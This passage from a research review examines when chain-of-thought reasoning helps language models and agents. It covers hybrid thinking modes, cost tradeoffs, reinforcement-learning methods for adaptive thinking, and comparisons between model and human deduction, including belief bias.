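SwiftSage, which Christianos and colleagues also adapted, uses a fixed rule for when to deliberate. A small, fast model called Swift picks actions until the agent has gone five turns in a row without a reward. A stronger model, Sage, then writes a plan and a short list of actions, and Swift takes over again when the list runs out. Christianos and colleagues used the rule on three tasks, ALFWorld, WebShop and BabyAI, that give a reward only at the end. In practice, the rule therefore works as a timer and switches to Sage even when the agent is doing well.

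With SwiftSage, five of six models did better on ALFWorld than with worked examples alone, and five did better on WebShop, but only two did on BabyAI. We can't credit all of these gains to deliberation, because SwiftSage uses a stronger model as well as a plan.

Some designers want the written steps for their own sake. *SimSpark* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) simulates people on a small social network. Its CoT prompts generate each simulated user's reasons for acting or not acting, and the interface displays them. One of the five professionals the researchers interviewed beforehand had asked to see the logic behind the simulated behaviour. A designer with this goal might keep CoT on even if it made no difference to the behaviour. The reasons would still mislead the people studying the simulation if they were plausible but unfaithful.

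A designer can also use chain of thought to produce training data, then delete the reasoning from that data. Christianos and colleagues collected successful runs from OpenChat-3.5 with reasoning turned on, deleted the thoughts, and trained Llama 2-7B on the actions alone. This raised Llama's success rate on new ALFWorld episodes from 0 to 50%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 88%. Reinforcement learning without the example runs reached only 4%. OpenChat-3.5, with worked examples in its prompt, had succeeded 27% of the time. So a model trained for a narrow task may not need chain of thought, even when it can help a designer gather the training data.

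### The same weights in both modes

Switching CoT on through the prompt is an imperfect way to test its effect, because the model may write out steps without being asked, as GPT-3.5 did on GSM8K. Comparing an ordinary model with a separate reasoning model is no better, because the two differ in more than whether they reason before answering. Similarly, Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* that when a whole agent improves, it is often hard to tell whether the framework or the model is responsible.

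Hybrid models allow a cleaner comparison. A hybrid model is a single network that can answer with or without thinking, depending on an on/off flag the designer sets in the request. Both modes use the same weights, so a difference in results can't come from a difference in what the network has learned.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, used this flag to test whether thinking helps a model weigh evidence. They compared both modes in four hybrid models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B. They left out OLMo 3.1 because its thinking and non-thinking versions are separate sets of weights. The Qwen comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of thinking, because they used slightly different sampling settings in each mode.

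In each trial, the model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. One source, an analyst, sometimes supported a claim with statistics that couldn't be right. In one version, the analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and reported 75% retention, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many accounts, the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%.

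Pradhan and Goley measured how far the analyst pulled the model's estimate away from the other sources. If *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's figure and *c* the average of the others, the analyst's influence is

(ŷ − c) / (a − c).

If the analyst reports 49%, the others average 82% and the model estimates 55%, the influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82. A value of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

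A careful reader would give much less weight to impossible statistics, which no real sample of the given size could produce, than to valid ones. Pradhan and Goley report that none of the four models did so in either mode, and that the analyst's influence differed by at most 0.03 between the two kinds of statistics. Elsewhere they report a wider gap for Sonnet, 0.64 with impossible statistics and 0.72 with valid ones, so that model may have discounted the impossible ones a little, but still by less than they warranted.

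Thinking did change how much the analyst's presentation affected the models. The table shows how much more the analyst influenced them with a sound method and valid statistics than with a bare claim, when no other source agreed.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.11 |

With thinking, three of the four models gave more weight to a well-presented claim relative to a bare one. That is reasonable when the evidence is good, but here the models did not check the numbers any more closely.

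This experiment measured how much weight the models gave a source, not their ability to spot the error. When Pradhan and Goley showed them the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all four identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the chat task, Sonnet's chain of thought questioned the analyst's statistics in only 29% of the retention trials that contained the error, and even when it did, it still endorsed the analyst about half the time. The models seldom applied what they knew, and turning on thinking mode wasn't enough to change that.

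Specific instructions had more effect than general ones. Adding "Think carefully and critically evaluate all sources" changed almost nothing, but a checklist that included comparing the precision of each figure with its sample size lowered Opus's reliance on the impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, and its reliance on valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, because reliance on good evidence also fell. That seems too harsh for Opus, which relied on both kinds almost equally before the checklist but relied on valid statistics more by 0.22 with it. Haiku's reliance on the impossible statistics barely changed, however, and Qwen's reliance on both kinds rose. Pradhan and Goley also point out that the checklist is unrealistic, because its author has to know in advance what kind of error to expect.

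The same flag can make a large difference on other tasks. In Du and colleagues' study of smaller Qwen3 models, thinking mode greatly increased the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely throughout. A gain on one kind of problem may not carry over to another, so tasks that require inferring a rule from examples need their own test.

### Choosing the setting by gain and cost

A designer can decide by running the same tasks in both modes and comparing the gain with the cost. Let *s₁* and *s₀* be the success rates with thinking on and off, *k₁* and *k₀* the average costs per task, and *V* the value of one more success. Thinking pays when

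(s₁ − s₀) × V > k₁ − k₀.

On ALFWorld, zero-shot CoT raised GPT-3.5's success rate by 20 percentage points. If each success were worth $1, a designer could justify paying up to 20 cents more per task for the written steps. On HotpotQA, CoT made results worse, so it would have been a bad choice even if the extra tokens were free. *V* should also reflect the harm that a failure does, so an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file may justify more thinking than one that suggests films.

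Designers have to count tokens over the whole task, because agents often reread old thoughts and because thinking may reduce the number of turns. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens of thought on each of 30 turns and keeps them all in its prompt. It writes 6,000 tokens, but it rereads the first thought 29 times, the second 28 times, and so on, which adds 200 × 435 = 87,000 input tokens. Providers usually charge less for input than for output, and the designer can delete old thoughts, but the rereading can easily cost more than the writing.

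The test also needs enough tasks, because with 50 in each mode and success rates near 50%, chance alone often produces a difference of 10 percentage points. Measuring a 5-point gain with reasonable confidence takes about 800 separate tasks per mode, though fewer may be enough if both modes attempt the same ones. Counting unreadable responses separately from wrong answers also helps. If thinking mainly causes formatting errors, a worked example or a separate call for the action may fix them, and the designer can then repeat the comparison.

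The same tradeoff applies to settings that use even more compute. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, self-consistency with five chains raised the score from 66.4 to 74.1 but used roughly five times the compute of one chain. Whether the 7.7-point gain justifies the extra compute depends on the application.

Results from one model also may not hold for the next. In a two-agent version of GSM8K, zero-shot CoT raised GPT-3.5's score from 52.2 to 59.8, while GPT-4 scored 89.7 without the instruction and 90.2 with it. A designer who turned the instruction on for GPT-3.5 and kept it after upgrading to GPT-4 would have paid for any extra tokens in return for a gain of only 0.5 points.

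## How models learn when to think

Some turns in a task need far more thought than others, but a designer who turns thinking on or off for the whole task gets the same setting on every turn. *Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find and use a thermometer in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. Deciding which rooms to search first takes some planning, but once the agent has opened the bathroom door, it just has to go through. Adaptive thinking leaves the choice to the model. Anthropic now builds it into its commercial models, and researchers have published several ways to train it into small ones.

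### Effort settings in Claude

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Steering thinking*, Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much. It may answer a simple factual question without thinking, but think more about a difficult debugging task. Claude can also think between tool calls, so an agent can consider one result before choosing its next action.

Developers no longer set a budget of thinking tokens. Their main control is an effort setting, which guides the choice without fixing it.

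| Effort | What Anthropic says Claude does |
|---|---|
| Low | Minimises thinking and skips it on simple tasks |
| Medium | Thinks moderately and may skip simple queries |
| High (default) | Almost always thinks |
| Extra high | Always thinks deeply |
| Max | Always thinks, with no limit on depth |

At the default effort setting, the model mostly adapts how much it thinks, and a developer who wants it to skip thinking often has to lower the effort. This setting changes how readily the model thinks, unlike the on/off switches in the previous section.

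Plain instructions also influence when a model thinks. Anthropic suggests that an agent's software could add "Please think hard before responding" to messages at planning steps and ask for a direct answer at routine ones. This can be cheaper than changing the effort setting partway through a conversation, because the provider stores a processed copy of a long prompt for reuse, and a new effort value makes the stored messages unusable. In Anthropic's example, switching from high to medium effort meant processing about 3,500 tokens again.

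Anthropic charges for thinking tokens as output, even if the developer sees only a summary of them. Thinking tokens also count towards the limit on a response's length, so a limit high enough for a direct answer may cut off the answer when the model thinks first.

AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud, covers slightly older models. Opus 4.5 needed a fixed thinking budget, but Opus 4.7 doesn't accept one. AWS says adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed budget, but gives no figures. It also warns that steering Claude to think less may reduce quality.

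Some developers let the designer choose whether the model thinks. Qwen3 32B, one of the hybrid models that Pradhan and Goley tested, has a flag for this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-5 and Claude as relying on "black-box routing" in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, meaning that outsiders can't see how the choice is made. Anthropic's guide explains how to steer the choice but not how the company trained Claude to make it, so the best public evidence on training comes from small open models.

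### Rewarding the first choice

Most published methods train a model to choose between thinking before it answers and answering directly. A reasoning model normally writes its thoughts between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. To skip thinking, it writes the closing marker immediately after the opening one. Training therefore has to change the probability of a single early token.

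Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *AdaptThink*, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers and adds a small bonus for not thinking. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, kept the two modes and also charged for the length of the thinking. Their reward for a response is

r = V(1 + λδ) − α.

Here *V* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and δ is 0.05. The value α is 0.9 times the original model's success rate on that problem, so it is high for easy problems. If the model skips thinking, λ is 1 and a correct answer earns the full bonus. If it thinks,

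λ = exp(−Tα/τ),

where *T* is the number of tokens in the response and τ is the original model's average for the problem. The bonus therefore shrinks as the response gets longer, and it shrinks faster on easy problems.

Suppose the original model always solves a problem, so α = 0.9, and a response with thinking has the average length, so T = τ. Then λ is about 0.41. A correct answer gets a reward of about 0.12 with thinking and 0.15 without, while a wrong answer gets −0.9 either way. Skipping thinking gives a higher average reward only if it keeps more than 1.02/1.05, or about 97%, of the accuracy that thinking gives. For a problem that the original model solves a quarter of the time, the threshold rises to about 99%. The length penalty is therefore small, and it favours direct answers only where thinking adds almost no accuracy.

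### Why training can collapse

Reinforcement learning can easily push a model into using only one depth of thinking. Yang and colleagues began with a model that had learned four depths from a balanced set of examples. After they trained it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, the model used the deepest one on 76.8% of turns in the household game ALFWorld.

GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares each result with the group's average. Every token in an attempt then gets the same credit. If attempts with deep thinking succeed more often, deep thinking gets credit on every turn, including turns where the agent would have taken the same action without it. Yang and colleagues' reward also did not penalize length, so nothing discouraged the extra thinking.

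Training produces little evidence about a mode that the model rarely uses. If a model skips thinking 2% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 attempts will contain no direct answers. Reasoning models start near this point because their earlier training taught them to think before every answer. Shim and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from AdaptThink, which forces half of the training attempts into each mode and corrects the updates for the altered proportions.

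A model can also collapse into never thinking. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, trained models to answer questions about documents and charts, and with plain GRPO the model soon stopped thinking altogether. They attribute this to how GRPO divides credit by the length of a response. The opening choice of whether to think gets a fiftieth of the credit in a correct response of 50 tokens, but only a five-hundredth in one of 500, so choosing not to think, which gives the shorter response, is reinforced ten times as strongly.

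This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues' version of GRPO also averages over length, yet it collapsed towards deep thinking. The direction of collapse probably depends on how much thinking helps. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, one of Wang and colleagues' finished models scored 88.5% when forced to think and 88.4% when forced not to. With so little to gain from thinking, even a small bias towards short responses could make a model collapse towards not thinking.

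Wang and colleagues' solution gives the opening choice a separate reward, based on its entropy. If the model thinks with probability *p*, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when both modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain to pick one. The reward favours high entropy early in training, which keeps both modes in the sample, and low entropy later, so that the model settles on a mode for each question. The timing matters. When they favoured low entropy from the start, the model never thought. When they favoured high entropy throughout, it thought on 75.6% of ChartQA questions but only 48.4% of those in OCR-Reasoning, a much harder set.

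Kim and colleagues train the model by adjusting only the probability of the first token, which they call the root token. The model still writes complete responses during training, half in each mode, and software counts how many are correct. The researchers report that this takes about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods.

However, the formula can push the model towards the mode that works less often on a given problem, because it compares each mode's success on that problem with the mode's own average over the batch, not with the other mode's success on the same problem. Suppose direct answers succeed 50% of the time on average and answers with thinking 80%. If the rates for one problem are 60% and 80%, the formula pushes the model towards answering directly, although thinking solves that problem more often.

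### How often the trained models think

Shim and colleagues measured how often AdaptThink and When2Think thought on five sets of maths and science problems. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters.

| Problems | AdaptThink | When2Think |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-Plus (altered grade-school maths) | 12.5% | 59.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 19.5% | 85.3% |
| Minerva (undergraduate science) | 41.3% | 91.0% |
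| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 52.0% | 100% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 63.3% | 100% |

When2Think and AdaptThink both thought least often on the grade-school problems and most often on AIME, but their rates differed greatly. On MATH-500, which grades problems from 1 to 5 by difficulty, When2Think thought on about 20% of the easiest problems and over 70% of the hardest. The original model, which always thought, solved 71.0% of the hardest problems with an average of 6,830 tokens. When2Think solved 70.7% with 4,554 tokens, a third fewer, while AdaptThink solved 65.2% with 2,525.

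This advantage may not hold for larger models. On AIME 2024, When2Think led 56.0% to 44.7% with the smaller model, but only 68.7% to 68.0% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Shim and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of three attempts was correct.

Learning to skip thinking also did little for accuracy, though it saved tokens. Shim and colleagues trained a version of When2Think without the forced mix of modes. It scored slightly higher on GSM-Plus than the full version (86.8% against 85.7%) but used 1,652 tokens per response instead of 1,052. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from other parts of the training.

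"Not thinking" is a slightly misleading label. Shim and colleagues asked for a step-by-step solution in both modes, and skipping thinking removes only the separate block before the solution. When2Think's direct answers averaged 538 tokens on GSM-Plus, and AdaptThink's averaged more than 3,200 on AIME 2024. Visible solutions of that length can easily contain a chain of thought.

When2Think's tendency to skip thinking didn't transfer well beyond maths, the only subject in the training data. On questions from 13 subjects, it thought on 94.6% of the easy ones and 97.1% of the hard ones. It skipped thinking most often in maths, where it still thought on 64% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones.

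In Wang and colleagues' tests, AdaThinking-E thought on 24.3% of ChartQA questions and 61.9% of OCR-Reasoning questions. It scored 89.1% and 26.5% respectively, slightly above the 88.5% and 26.1% it scored when forced to think every time. The method's reward contains hand-written rules that favour thinking when both modes do badly, and direct answers when both do moderately well or both do very well, although Wang and colleagues present the method as free of human judgements about when thinking is necessary. The thinking rate depends on the thresholds the researchers set in these rules as well as on the questions. Changing the thresholds moved the rate on ChartQA from 3.4% to 24.3%, while accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.1%.

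Kim and colleagues found that the probability a model assigned to the opening token could sort problems fairly well before any root-token training. After briefly fine-tuning the model, they used this probability to pick 62 of the 500 MATH-500 problems for direct answers, and the model got 93.6% of them right. Accuracy over the full set was 83.8%, compared with 83.6% when the model thought about every problem. Accuracy fell to 82.2% when the model answered 155 problems directly.

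### Four depths on every turn

Yang and colleagues' system, CogRouter, chooses among four depths of thinking on every turn. At depth 1, the agent writes only a fixed sentence saying it has finished thinking. At depth 2, it describes its situation and the available actions, and at depth 3 it adds the goal and a reflection on what it has done so far. At depth 4, it also weighs the likely results of several actions. The agent writes the depth number first, then the thought, then the action.

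To create training examples, Yang and colleagues first had GPT-4o play two games, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, without writing any reasoning. For each turn, they then picked a reasoning depth at random and prompted GPT-4o to write a thought that led to the action it had already taken. The agent, a separate model, therefore learned to think from explanations written after the fact. These may be plausible, but they did not influence GPT-4o's choice of actions.

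Reinforcement learning then teaches the agent which depth to use. For each turn in a successful attempt, the software keeps the action fixed, generates a thought at each depth, and measures how strongly the model predicts the action after each thought. With *N* tokens in the action, the confidence at depth *k* is

C_k = (1/N) Σ_n log p(a_n | history, depth k, thought k, a_{<n}).

This is the average log probability of the action's tokens, where a_{<n} stands for the tokens before the *n*th. The software normalises the four values with their mean μ and standard deviation σ, turns them into weights with a softmax, and multiplies each weight by the attempt's advantage *A*, its score relative to the group:

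z_k = (C_k − μ) / σ

g_k = exp(m z_k) / Σ_j exp(m z_j)

A_k = g_k A

The parameter *m*, which Yang and colleagues call the temperature, controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident depth. In an invented example with *m* = 1, the confidences are −1.2, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.7, with a mean of −0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.31.

| Depth | Confidence | Normalised | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
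| 1 | −1.2 | −1.62 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

If half of the attempts at the task succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of 1, so the last column also gives the credit for each depth. Depth 2 gets the most credit, so the agent becomes more likely to use it in similar situations. Yang and colleagues set *m* to 2, which would sharpen the weights to about 0.003, 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09. In failed attempts, every token keeps the original negative advantage.

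CogRouter was compared on ALFWorld with agents that reasoned at one fixed depth or in free form. All of them started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Agent | Success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Always depth 1 | 76.5% | 357 |
| Always depth 4 | 86.5% | 4,641 |
| Free-form reasoning | 81.5% | 4,069 |
| CogRouter | 92.5% | 1,739 |

CogRouter used depth 1 on 55.0% of turns and depth 4 on 12.3%. In ScienceWorld, depth 4 fell from 21.9% of turns at the start of a task to 6.8% later, and by the end CogRouter used depth 1 on 94.8% of turns.

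The saving in tokens is large and convincing. The gain in success over the deepest setting is less certain because it is only 12 tasks out of 200, barely enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Yang and colleagues trained the other agents with GRPO, while their own method takes about 1.4 times as long and learns from four versions of every successful turn. Some of the gain may come from this extra training rather than choosing the depth well.

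The confidence score also has problems, because a model can be confident in a wrong action. An agent might open two wrong cupboards before it finds the notebook and still finish the task. The method would then give the most credit to whichever thought made the model most confident in opening the wrong cupboard. The prompts that generate the alternative thoughts also include the action, so a thought can score well by restating the action without giving a good reason for it.

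Normalising also hides how much the depths differ. Confidences of −0.012, −0.004, −0.005 and −0.007 would produce the same weights as in the table, even though the model would be almost certain of the action at every depth.

It isn't entirely clear why this score leads to so little thinking, since it doesn't penalize length. Yang and colleagues explain the failure of one variant of the method by saying that depth 1 gives lower confidence. If that were also true in successful attempts, the score would steer the agent away from the depth it ended up using most.

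### When thinking makes an agent worse

Yang and colleagues' fixed-depth agents did better on ALFWorld with the deepest thinking than with the shallowest, although the deepest was wasteful. Other agents do worse when they think more. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the same base model trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1. It succeeded 2.5% of the time on average across the two games, compared with 26.5% for the ordinary version, and used about 24 times as many tokens. That training may also have damaged its ability to follow the games' instructions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to longer thinking.

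*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied overthinking in software engineering agents. It scored 4,018 attempts by how far the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of acting and looking at the results. Some agents kept planning without acting, some issued several actions without waiting for a response, and some gave up because they predicted failure. Agents with higher scores solved fewer problems. This is a correlation, and hard problems could cause both long deliberation and failure, but an agent that predicts a test's result instead of running the test misses useful information.

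*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri et al., 2025) found that agents did worse at long tasks when they planned before every action than when they planned only some of the time. Agents that never planned also did badly. One likely reason that constant planning hurts is that an agent may replace each plan before it has had time to work. If so, better plans wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent also needs to stick with a plan long enough to finish it.

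### The comparison with fast and slow thought

These methods can be compared to fast and slow thinking in people. Shim and colleagues use System 1 and System 2 as a "conceptual lens". Yang and colleagues go further and base their four depths on ACT-R, psychologist John Anderson's theory of human cognition. They call depth 1 "instinctive response" and say it is cognitively plausible that the agent plans first and acts by routine later.

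People behave similarly, in that they tend to deliberate more about unfamiliar problems than routine ones. But learning to allocate tokens this way doesn't by itself show that a model has two systems. A pupil who knows only one method of long division also writes more lines for larger numbers. CogRouter likewise uses the same weights and layers to process every token at every depth.

In ACT-R, practice also turns deliberate steps into automatic procedures, which is a stronger claim than that effort varies. CogRouter's agent used depth 1 more often after training, which looks a little like this but doesn't show that earlier deliberation had become automatic, because the training directly adjusted how likely the agent was to choose each depth. Better evidence would be a change inside the model that damaged its performance in one mode but not the other.

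Some agents have two systems because their designers built them that way. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) describes an agent made of a Talker, which replies to the user quickly, and a Reasoner, which plans, uses tools and updates a memory that the Talker reads. This may be a good way to keep a conversation moving while slower work continues, but it doesn't show whether a language model would develop such a division through training.

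## Does a chain of thought deduce as people do?

Deduction is a good subject for comparing models with people because logic determines the right answers and psychologists have recorded people's errors for decades. A model could resemble people by giving the same answers, making the same errors, or following the same procedure, but one resemblance doesn't guarantee the others. For example, two pupils may both know that 6 × 4 is 24 and both get 7 × 8 wrong, although one adds up sevens and the other recites a table from memory.

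Errors that models and people share are better evidence that they reason alike than shared correct answers are, because any two good reasoners will agree on most problems. But different procedures can also produce the same errors.

### Three accounts of human deduction

Comparing the procedures requires knowing how people deduce, and psychologists disagree about that. Martin Braine and Lance Rips argued that people apply formal rules, which depend on a sentence's form, not its content. One such rule derives "q" from "if p then q" and "p". Someone who knows that the match is off if it rains, and sees rain, can use this rule to conclude at once that the match is off. If they learn instead that the match is on, they may have to suppose that it is raining, derive that the match is off, notice the contradiction and drop the supposition. This account predicts more errors when a proof needs more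 steps, or when no single rule covers the inference.

Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people imagine situations in which the premises are true and draw the conclusion from them. *AI Mental Models* (Anthony, 2026) describes a recent version of this theory, in which people first build a single mental model and may then search for alternatives and counterexamples. On this account, people err mostly because they stop too early, so problems with several possible situations should be harder.

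Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people judge how probable a conclusion is, given the premises and whatever else they know. On this view, many apparent errors are reasonable answers to a question about likelihood that the experimenter didn't mean to ask.

The accounts differ most clearly over belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give this example of a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

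- All flowers need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore roses are flowers.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises allow roses to be something else that needs water. The flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form: "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects." People with belief bias tend to accept the first argument and reject the second. They also tend to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk."

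Formal rules apply in the same way to the arguments about roses and mice, so a rule theorist has to explain belief bias with something outside the rules, such as a guess that overrides them. On the mental-model account, people have little reason to look for a counterexample to a believable conclusion. On the probabilistic account, prior belief is part of the judgement from the start.

Anthony cites a 2012 meta-analysis that collected people's answers to all 64 pairs of premises in classical syllogisms and found that no existing theory captured the full pattern. Anthony then trained a tiny neural network to predict what share of people would choose each of nine responses, including "no valid conclusion". The network has an "intuition" pathway with 165 parameters and a "deliberation" pathway with 470. On syllogisms left out of training, the predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.73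 for intuition and 0.82 for deliberation. A program based on mental models reaches about 0.80, though that figure comes from the full set of syllogisms.

This network isn't a language model and writes no chain of thought. Its answers and errors resemble people's because Anthony trained it on people's answers and errors. But with 635 parameters, it fits people's answers about as well as a leading theory does, without constructing situations or searching for counterexamples step by step. A close match in errors is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons by the same procedure as people.

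### One puzzle, two strategies

Written steps seem to offer more direct evidence of procedure, since we can see which strategy they follow. Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, use puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. In one of them, three people make these statements:

- A: If C tells the truth, B lies.
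- B: Exactly one of A and C tells the truth.
- C: A tells the truth.

One way to solve it is to suppose that C is a liar and follow the consequences. C's statement is then false, so A is a liar too, and A's statement must also be false. But an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true, which would make C a truth-teller. This contradicts the supposition, so C must be a truth-teller. C's statement is therefore true, so A is a truth-teller, and A's statement then makes B a liar.

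The other way is to build a chain of implications without supposing anything. C says that A is a truth-teller, so A and C must be the same kind. B says that they are different kinds, so B is a liar. The second part of A's statement is therefore true, which makes the whole statement true and A a truth-teller. C is the same kind as A, so C is also a truth-teller.

People use both strategies and can switch between them. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mondorf and Plank (2024) found both in language models' answers to logic puzzles, and each model used one more than the other. Zephyr-7B supposed a case in 60% of its answers, while Llama-2-70B built a chain in 50%. We can't tell from these strategies which theory of human deduction the models fit, because a supposition could be a step in a formal proof or an imagined situation.

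Zhang and colleagues then asked whether a prompt could make models change strategy. They tested Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Without instructions, Phi-4 supposed a case in 88% of the answers the researchers read and built a chain in 12%. The table shows how often the models followed an instruction and how many puzzles they solved.

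| Instruction | Phi-4 followed it | Phi-4 accuracy | R1-trained model followed it | R1-trained model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.2% | – | 63.4% |
| Suppose a case | 99% | 45.1% | 81% | 62.7% |
| Build a chain | 61% | 49.0% | 53% | 62.5% |

The instructions greatly changed the written strategy but barely affected accuracy. Perhaps the two strategies work equally well on these puzzles. Or the instructions may have changed how the models wrote up their reasoning more than how they found the answer, which reading the text can't rule out.

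Zhang and colleagues see more potential in choosing the right strategy for each puzzle. With four strategy prompts, including two that combine statements in other ways, Phi-4 got at least one right answer on 82.9% of the puzzles. However, the models sampled their answers at random, so four tries with the same prompt would also help. If Phi-4 had a 47% chance on every try, it would solve 92% of the puzzles in four independent tries. The 82.9% result therefore doesn't show that different puzzles need different strategies.

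### Valid steps that lead nowhere

A reasoner can take only valid steps and still fail to reach the answer. Suppose Rex is a dog, every dog is a mammal, every dog is loyal, and every mammal is warm-blooded. The question is whether Rex is warm-blooded. Inferring that Rex is loyal is valid but doesn't help answer it. With dozens of premises, a reasoner can easily follow a useless line of inference and never return to the one that matters.

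Saparov and He built PrOntoQA in 2022 to separate these two abilities. It generates logic problems and checks each written step as well as the final answer. The models of the time often took valid steps but had trouble choosing among several valid ones. Checking the steps was more informative than scoring answers alone because it showed where the written proofs went wrong. The study didn't compare the models with people, and it predates reasoning models that learned in training to abandon a failed approach and try another.

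A person or model can know every formal rule and still need a way to decide which one to use next. A chain of thought can therefore contain valid steps whether or not the model searches for a proof as a person would.

### Belief bias in language models

Early comparisons found some striking similarities between the errors of language models and those of people. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) reported that language models, like people, show content effects, meaning that they reason differently about the same logical form when the subject changes. According to Tang and Kejriwal, the models tested in that study included Chinchilla, several versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, and the tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging syllogisms, and the Wason selection task, in which a person chooses the cards that could show a rule to be false.

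Eisape and colleagues (2024) compared models with people on syllogisms. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing that modern models largely succeed at syllogisms, but that irrelevant changes of order affect their answers. So the models could be mostly right and still make some of the same errors as people.

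Poddar and colleagues tested belief bias in 14 more recent models. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each by replacing the meaningful words with invented ones such as "blargs", by swapping the premises, and by doing both. Each model judged all 160 syllogisms with four kinds of prompt. Their measure of belief bias was how much more accurate a model was when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and was positive for 12 of the 14 models.

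Much of this gap probably comes from the mix of valid and invalid syllogisms rather than from belief. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with invented words as unbelievable, which made the two groups very uneven. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 syllogisms where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that called every syllogism invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, so it would appear to have a large belief bias even if it ignored the content entirely.

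The last column of the table gives the estimated gap each model would show if content did not affect the share of valid syllogisms it accepted or the share of invalid ones. The estimates follow from the precision and recall figures that Poddar and colleagues report.

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap in points | Estimated gap without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
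| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | +0.9 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |

Llama 3.2 3B rejected most valid syllogisms, which accounts for nearly all of its gap. Gemma accepted most syllogisms, valid or not, which hid what may be a real belief bias of about 11 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also seems to have a bias of roughly 10 points. Across all 14 models, accepting or rejecting too many syllogisms would account for about 7 of the 10.8 points.

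Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models excel at logic but perform near chance at judging plausibility, the opposite of people. The data can't support this, because the researchers never asked the models about plausibility. They rescored the models' answers about validity as if they were answers about plausibility. A model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% on that measure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 51.7%.

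The study also provides little evidence about chain of thought. One prompt instructed the models to think step by step, but also to respond with exactly one word. Out of 6,720 judgements, the models got 389 right only with the direct prompt and 374 right only with the step-by-step prompt. The study had no human participants, so it can show how often the models gave the logically correct answer, but not how closely their errors matched people's.

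Belief bias can survive even when models write out their steps. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chains of thought that look logical but justify whichever conclusion is more plausible. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that people also show belief bias when they take their time and reason aloud, though less than under time pressure.

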